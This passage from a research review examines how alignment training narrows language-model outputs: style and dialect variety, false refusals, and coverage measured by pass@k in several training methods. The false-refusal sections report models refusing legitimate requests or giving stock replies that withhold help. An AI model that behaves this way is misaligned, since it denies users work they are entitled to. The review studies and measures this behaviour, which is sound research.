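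The models in the study were fairly small, but a larger model would not necessarily do better. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had no consistent advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned versions produced less varied stories than the base versions, and in most tests the larger instruction-tuned models produced the least varied stories. That experiment measured variety in content, so it provides little evidence about style.

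### Style before and after alignment

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured style at each stage of training. They gave the openings of human-written stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared five continuations of each opening with the original ending. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), writing workshops (230) and StoryStar, a self-publishing website (100).

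They used StyleDistance, an embedding trained to represent style independently of content. After averaging the embeddings of the sentences in each continuation, they measured how widely these averages $\bar z$ spread, relative to human writing:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar z_{\text{model}})}{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar z_{\text{human}})}$$

The numerator and denominator each sum the variance across all dimensions. A value of 1 means the model's style varies as much between stories as the human authors' style does.

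For *New Yorker* stories, this ratio fell from 6.03 for the base model to 0.52 for the final one. But the base model had received only the story's opening, while the others also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues therefore ran a control on matched stories, giving the base model the instruction too.

| Source | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
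|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshops | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Most of the drop for *The New Yorker* came from the instruction, which left the model's weights unchanged. With the same instruction, the final model's variation was still lower than the base model's, by about 47% for *The New Yorker*, 33% for the workshop stories and 67% for StoryStar. This is good evidence that alignment training narrowed this model's style.

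It is less clear how much of the lost variation was worth keeping. Without the instruction, the base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the originals, so some of its variety may have come from run-on or badly punctuated text. Li and colleagues did not filter out poor continuations before measuring variation. Simple features such as comma use and word length also varied less in the final model's writing than in human writing, but only by 27%.

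The change also depended on which human writing was the reference. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the model's style and each human source with maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two distributions match. From the base to the final model, the distance rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for *The New Yorker* but fell from 0.09 to 0.02 for the workshop stories. An evaluator with only the workshop stories would have concluded that alignment made the model's style more human. The final model wrote in almost the same style whichever source it was continuing. The largest distance between any two sources was 0.61 for the human texts and 0.01 for the model's continuations.

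Other models did not all follow this pattern. Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the same three sources. Variation in style fell in five of the nine comparisons and rose in four, including all three for Llama.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Grammatical features are easier to interpret than an embedding. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text and asked them to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The human texts ranged from academic articles to television scripts. The researchers then counted 66 features, such as passive verbs and hedging phrases, in 8,290 sets of continuations.

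The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "evading the blow", two to five times as often as people. The prompts gave these models an example of the right style and explicitly asked them to match it, so the difference isn't just a default that users can easily change. But a shift in averages doesn't necessarily mean less variety, and the base models also produced faulty text, including one Llama document that repeated the name Deborah 308 times.

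*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) measured range directly by applying precision and recall to sentence structure. One program parsed each sentence into a grammar tree, and another measured how similar the trees were. In stories by six instruction-tuned models, precision was above 99%, but recall ranged from 35% for Llama to 75% for Qwen.

Guo and colleagues also compared the diversity scores of the instruction-tuned models with those of their base versions. After alignment, sentence structure was less varied and vocabulary was more varied. For OLMo, supervised fine-tuning changed little, and DPO produced both effects. Asking the models to be as creative as possible made almost no difference.

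*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues, 2026) found that newer, instruction-tuned models wrote news articles with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models without such tuning. The vocabulary result conflicts with other findings, possibly because of the type of writing or the choice of models. Changes in pretraining between the older and newer models could also explain the drop in variety.

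Base models do not reproduce human style perfectly. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 base, instruction-tuned and commercial models and found that each differed from human writing by more than 10% on at least 15 of 24 features. A gap between an aligned model and human writing may therefore predate alignment.

### Dialect, poetry and editing

Rare dialects are hard to measure by sampling, because a model may need thousands of prompts before it uses one unasked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "I was finna call you later", and having it choose between two endings with the same meaning, one in the same dialect ("but I hadda finish my homework first") and one in standard English.

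Half of the worked examples in the test begin in standard English. On an evenly balanced test, a model that always chose the standard ending would score 50% overall but 0% on African American English, so an evaluator should report the scores for the two dialects separately. An evaluator could also use the same items to compare a model before and after alignment, by reading the probability each version gives to each ending. This would show whether alignment made African American English less probable in a context that calls for it, but not whether the model can write a convincing page in it.

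A model can follow an unusual poetic form and still write predictably. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects from open-weight models. In one example, two models from different families opened their poems with almost the same phrase. Counting the forms each model used would not detect this repetition, so an evaluator also needs to compare the wording within each form. Attributing the repetition to alignment would also require poems from the base models.

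A model can also remove a style from someone else's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models that made only minimal edits to essays still cut pronoun use by 31% to 56% and increased adjective use by 40% to 87%. Human revisers usually changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

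### Telling a rare style from a flaw

The same sentence fragment can be a mistake or a deliberate choice. "Rain again. No letter." would be poor grammar in a legal contract but good prose in a fictional diary. Someone therefore has to decide whether a style was good before an evaluator can say that alignment removed a good style.

Grammar tests usually avoid judging unconventional style. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, requires its sentence writers to include only errors that a language authority would confirm without doubt, and to avoid stylistic issues and new words. That is sensible for a grammar test, but a model could get full marks and still "correct" every deliberate sentence fragment. Even an undisputed error can be useful in literature. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) cites work in disability studies on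 how stuttering and mishearing can create effects that fluent prose suppresses.

Automatic judges may penalise unconventional sentences especially heavily. *What is Good?* (2026) damaged one feature of literary texts at a time and had language models score the results. Damaging the sentence structure lowered the scores most, while simplifying the vocabulary made little difference. Guo and colleagues found that texts with more varied sentence structure often scored lower on automatic quality measures, and they suggest that the measures may miss the value of this variety. Neither result proves that judges penalise good sentence fragments, because the damaged sentences really were worse and the more varied ones might have been too. But both are reasons not to rely on an automatic judge alone.

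A judge that wrongly rejects a rare style when filtering the human reference can hide most of a model's loss of that style. Suppose that, of 1,000 human passages, 100 use sentence fragments deliberately and 50 contain them by mistake. The judge rejects 40 of the 50 mistakes but also 60 of the 100 deliberate uses. Of the 900 passages left, 40, or 4.4%, use fragments deliberately. A perfect judge would leave 100 out of 950, or 10.5%. If an aligned model uses deliberate fragments in 4% of its passages, its loss of the style appears to be about a tenth when measured against the biased reference, but is really about three fifths.

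Li and colleagues consider a related objection, that alignment works like a good editor, removing excess and imposing consistency. They reply that the final model overshoots. In the *New Yorker* test, sentences expressing conflict made up 47% of the base model's text, 20% of the human text and 8% of the final model's. The model's style also moved away from the one source that professional editors had worked on. This is a fair answer for the collection as a whole, but it can't show whether any particular unusual sentence deserved to stay.

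Evaluators can often tell from context whether a writer broke a convention on purpose. A writer who leaves out the subject of nearly every sentence is probably doing it deliberately, whereas a single missing subject in a formal report is probably a slip. The instructions can also help evaluators judge unconventional writing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) uses exercises that retell one story in many styles, including a telegraphic one, and a judge who knows that the prompt asked for this style has no reason to mark down its fragments. The paper also reports that both people and AI systems show bias about authorship when they judge literary style, so evaluators should hide whether a person or a model wrote each passage.

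Where the context doesn't settle the matter, evaluators can ask people who write in the style, just as OvertonBench asks people whether a response represents their own view. They could show these writers a model's corrections to their work and record which ones the writers accept. Evaluators can put cases that are still disputed in a separate category and calculate coverage with and without them. If the aligned model covers much less than the base model in both calculations, the conclusion doesn't depend on how evaluators classify the disputed cases.

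## Measuring the loss of valid answers in unusual cases

A language model can fail people with unusual needs by refusing an unusual but legitimate request, or by giving a stock reply that doesn't help. It can also fail them on an ordinary request, such as a mathematics problem, when the right answer is one it rarely produces. An evaluator can find refusals by trying many prompts, but finding rare answers takes many attempts at the same prompt.

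### Refusals as lost coverage

Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen program, and the model replies that it can't help with killing. This is a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a request that the model should have answered. The model has lost the whole acceptable range for that prompt, however varied its answers to other prompts are. Coverage here is the share of legitimate prompts that get a useful answer. If $u_i$ is the probability of a useful answer to prompt $i$, the expected coverage with one attempt at each of $N$ prompts is

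$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

Pooling outputs from many prompts can hide false refusals. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 legitimate prompts, ten of which sound dangerous, and one reference answer to each. A model that refuses those ten and answers the rest well could still score 0.99 on both precision and recall. The loss of 0.01 is no larger than the random variation in recall that Le Bronnec and colleagues found between repeated runs.

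Even that small loss may not show up. The reference answer about the frozen program probably lies close to the model's answers to other software questions, so it would count as covered. If the reference texts include proper refusals of harmful requests, the false refusals will resemble them and count towards precision. Scoring the ten prompts separately would give a coverage of zero.

### How false-refusal tests work

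The best-known tests, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), contain prompts that look unsafe but are safe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, which cover ten sensitive categories. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The false-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

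Indirect refusals matter because a stock reply can sound helpful without answering the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a response as a refusal if it gives only surface-level advice and withholds the main information, or if it dwells on risks and never addresses the request. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these replies.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids sampling by adding up the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set $\mathcal{S}$ of refusal phrases:

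$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} P(y \mid x)$$

This method can detect a refusal that would appear only once in 1,000 samples. But it misses stock replies that begin in other ways, and it can count good answers as refusals. For example, the set of openings includes "No," and "It is not recommended to", either of which could begin a correct answer to a question about mixing bleach with ammonia.

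### Current rates of false refusal

In August 2026, Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several of these benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer benchmark. Even 2.8% is only seven refusals in XSTest's 250 prompts, so XSTest can hardly distinguish current models any more.

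The gap between the benchmarks may exist because developers have had years to train on prompts like those in XSTest, or because FalseReject is harder. FalseReject may also include some requests that a careful developer would want a model to refuse.

Jordan's method could undercount stock replies because it counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one, and the judges had a separate label for partial answers. Jordan also recorded responses blocked by a provider's safety classifier separately. These blocks leave the user without an answer, but they aren't evidence that alignment training narrowed the model's own output distribution.

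Testing each prompt only once can also mislead. Jordan drew four more responses to each refused prompt outside the harmful set, and in 399 of about 4,500 cases the new responses were a clear mix of refusals and answers. The kind of help requested made a larger difference. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then always complied with 263 of them. Some of the original requests may have deserved a refusal, but a test that checks only whether a model will discuss a topic could still miss a loss of valid answers.

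A model that answers everything has no false refusals, so an evaluator also needs to test harmful prompts. Jordan's study, like OvertonBench, included no base models, so it can't show which refusals alignment training caused.

### Rare answers and pass@k

When a program can check the answers, the usual way to look for rare ones is pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, give the formula for one problem, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds:

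$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators generate $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number of correct ones, $c$. They then use the estimator

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. If one of ten attempts succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Putting $c/n = 0.1$ into the first formula would give 0.41. This shortcut underestimates pass@$k$ on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased.

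Suppose there are two problems. On each attempt, Model 1 solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Model 2 solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02.

| Attempts ($k$) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model 1 is clearly better for someone who wants one answer, but Model 2 overtakes it at four attempts and almost always solves both problems within 256. If Model 2 were a base model and Model 1 its aligned version, alignment training would have made the first problem much easier and the second impossible, but pass@1 would show only an improvement.

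Pass@k counts solved problems, not different solutions. A model that writes the same correct proof 256 times gets the same score as one that writes 256 different correct proofs. When answers are easy to guess, lucky guesses can also produce high scores at large values of $k$. For example, random guessing on four-option questions has a pass@16 of 99%. And a high pass@256 helps users only if they can recognise the right answer among 256 attempts.

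### Training towards the filtered distribution

Kruszewski and colleagues used pass@k to test whether training can remove wrong answers and keep rare right ones. Their models wrote proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks step by step, so lucky guesses are not a concern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems and had it attempt each of 200 other problems 256 times.

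Their method, α-DPG, takes the filtered distribution as its target and gives larger rewards to correct responses that the model produces too rarely. If $p$ is a response's probability under the target and $\pi$ its current probability, the reward is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p}{\pi}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

With $\alpha$ close to 1, training approximately minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, which mainly penalises wrong answers. With $\alpha = 0$ it minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises missing answers much more.

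In the earlier example, the filtered distribution assigns a probability of 62.5% to A and 2.5% to D. Suppose the model in training currently assigns 80% to A and 0.5% to D. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the reward is 2.34 for D, −0.17 for A and −1 for a wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.999$, the reward for both A and D is almost exactly 0, so the reward depends almost entirely on correctness.

The table compares this method with GRPO, the common algorithm that rewards responses for scoring above their group's average.

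| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made a single attempt much more reliable, but the starting model was ahead by the time each had 16 attempts, and it solved 11 more problems with 256. Lower values of $\alpha$ generally improved single-attempt performance less but kept more of the coverage. The differences at 256 attempts are small and quite noisy. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ solved only four more problems than the starting model, and moving $\alpha$ from 0.96 to 0.97 changed pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%.

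Kruszewski and colleagues also looked at individual problems. GRPO made many problems easy but left others unsolved in 256 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.25$, only three problems became unsolved. Some losses would occur by chance, because 256 attempts can easily miss a proof that the model rarely finds.

Pass@k does not measure the number of different proofs, so they separately measured the variety of premises, the already proved results that a proof uses. The starting model's variety was equivalent to about 63 equally common premises. It fell to 13 with GRPO and 48 with $\alpha = 0.25$. This count includes failed proofs, so a decrease in bad attempts may account for part of the drop.

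The target distribution has no trade-off between success on one attempt and success over many. Wrong proofs are filtered out of it, so a single sample from it would solve any problem that the starting model can solve at all. Its pass@1 would therefore be at least 86.5%, but no trained model got above about 72%. The experiment thus compares models that fall short of the target in different ways. It also covers only one task and one starting model.

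### Is the divergence or the target to blame?

Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of variety on reverse KL divergence, which standard reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, likewise argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* disputes that reverse KL explains the loss.

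If a model is flexible enough to reproduce a target distribution with two peaks, matching the target exactly minimizes both forward and reverse KL. The usual intuition that reverse KL tends to choose one peak and forward KL spreads across both comes from fitting a single bell curve to such a target. According to the paper, the problem is that the target itself often has only one large peak, because a weak penalty turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability.

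Changing the direction of the KL penalty does not solve this. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio, so a rare correct answer stays rare. This does not refute Kruszewski and colleagues, because they use forward KL differently. They measure the divergence between the model and the filtered distribution, whereas the penalty measures the divergence between the model and its starting point.

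The paper's remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of each good answer according to how rare it was in the base model. In the earlier example, A is 25 times as common as D in the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, MARA gives D a reward of 1.32 instead of 1, which makes A and D equally likely at the optimum.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model earned a reward of 1 for answering "1" or "2" and 0 for anything else. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often. The training process must have caused some of the collapse, because the training target alone can't explain it. Equal rewards preserve the starting ratio at the optimum, so ordinary training should have kept both answers unless that ratio was extreme, and it should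 never have made "2" the favourite.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. With pass-or-fail rewards, a smaller penalty moves the theoretical optimum towards the filtered distribution. But if the model can't represent that distribution exactly, a smaller penalty pushes the model towards a few valid outputs.

The A-to-D example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can either keep the filtered proportions and make mistakes 2% of the time, or always give A and make none. At $\beta = 0.1$, the varied model scores 0.965 on the training objective and the collapsed model scores 0.931. At $\beta = 0.01$, the collapsed model scores higher, 0.993 to 0.978, because the objective now penalizes mistakes more than missing answers.

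*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points to another cause: training can reward only the correct answers it happens to sample. In 16 attempts, the base model in the example has a 28% chance of producing D at least once but is almost certain to produce A. If D does not appear, it is not rewarded and becomes rarer as A becomes more common.

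They also found that a bonus for variety improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but worsened results on a mathematics benchmark whose problems have fewer solutions. Their own method gives the bonus only to correct responses.

Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have produced mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with a reverse KL penalty. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did better, but the model was compared with a modified version of its current distribution instead of the starting model's. Lambert describes an argument that reverse KL better preserves earlier knowledge because it lets a model move some of its probability towards a new task without disturbing the rest.

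Methods that use forward KL therefore do not reliably preserve variety. With graded rewards and a weak penalty, the target distribution is itself narrow, so approximating it more closely would not help. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the filtered distribution is a reasonable target, and the Lean experiment suggests that the choice of divergence affects how much of it the trained model retains.

### Accuracy without the lost coverage

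Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether a model can keep the accuracy it gains from reinforcement learning without losing coverage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

They also combined the two models. At each step, the combination uses the trained model's most probable next token if it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. The table includes a repetition with a larger model.

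| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| 4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| 4B, combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| 8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| 8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| 8B, combination | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

Training nearly doubled the 4B model's accuracy at one attempt, but this advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts. The combination kept most of the single-attempt gain and solved more problems than the trained model within 256 attempts. Choosing one model or the other for each whole response didn't have this effect. Such a mixture, with the same single-attempt accuracy as the combination, solved only 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts.

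The trained model was also more repetitive. Across sixteen responses, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2, and the combination 9.7. The trained model consistently began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model also had a habit of writing "Wait", but forcing the base model to write it at set points made it less accurate. The timing of such words seems to matter, as do the ordinary word choices that made up most of the replacements.

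These results suggest that much of the improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on the loss of variety, but they don't show that the combination can solve problems the base model can't. For the 4B models, the combination's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, though its lead over the trained model is less likely to be. Some successes at 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses, because only final answers were checked. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time. The combination also requires running both models at every step, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to study training, not as a practical product.

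Developers can also protect coverage before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of example responses that the model can already produce easily. Malladi and colleagues propose TailSFT, which skips the examples in each batch on which the model has improved most since fine-tuning began, so training concentrates on the rest. With Olmo 3 7B, TailSFT raised pass@16 on a set of Python problems from 74.7% to 78.8% and lowered pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4%. On AIME, pass@16 rose from 15.2% to 18.3% with little change in pass@1.

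After GRPO, models fine-tuned this way also scored higher, by up to 3.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem. Reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so an answer that becomes too rare during fine-tuning may never recover. Evaluators who measure pass@k only before and after reinforcement learning would miss that earlier loss, so they also need to test the base model.
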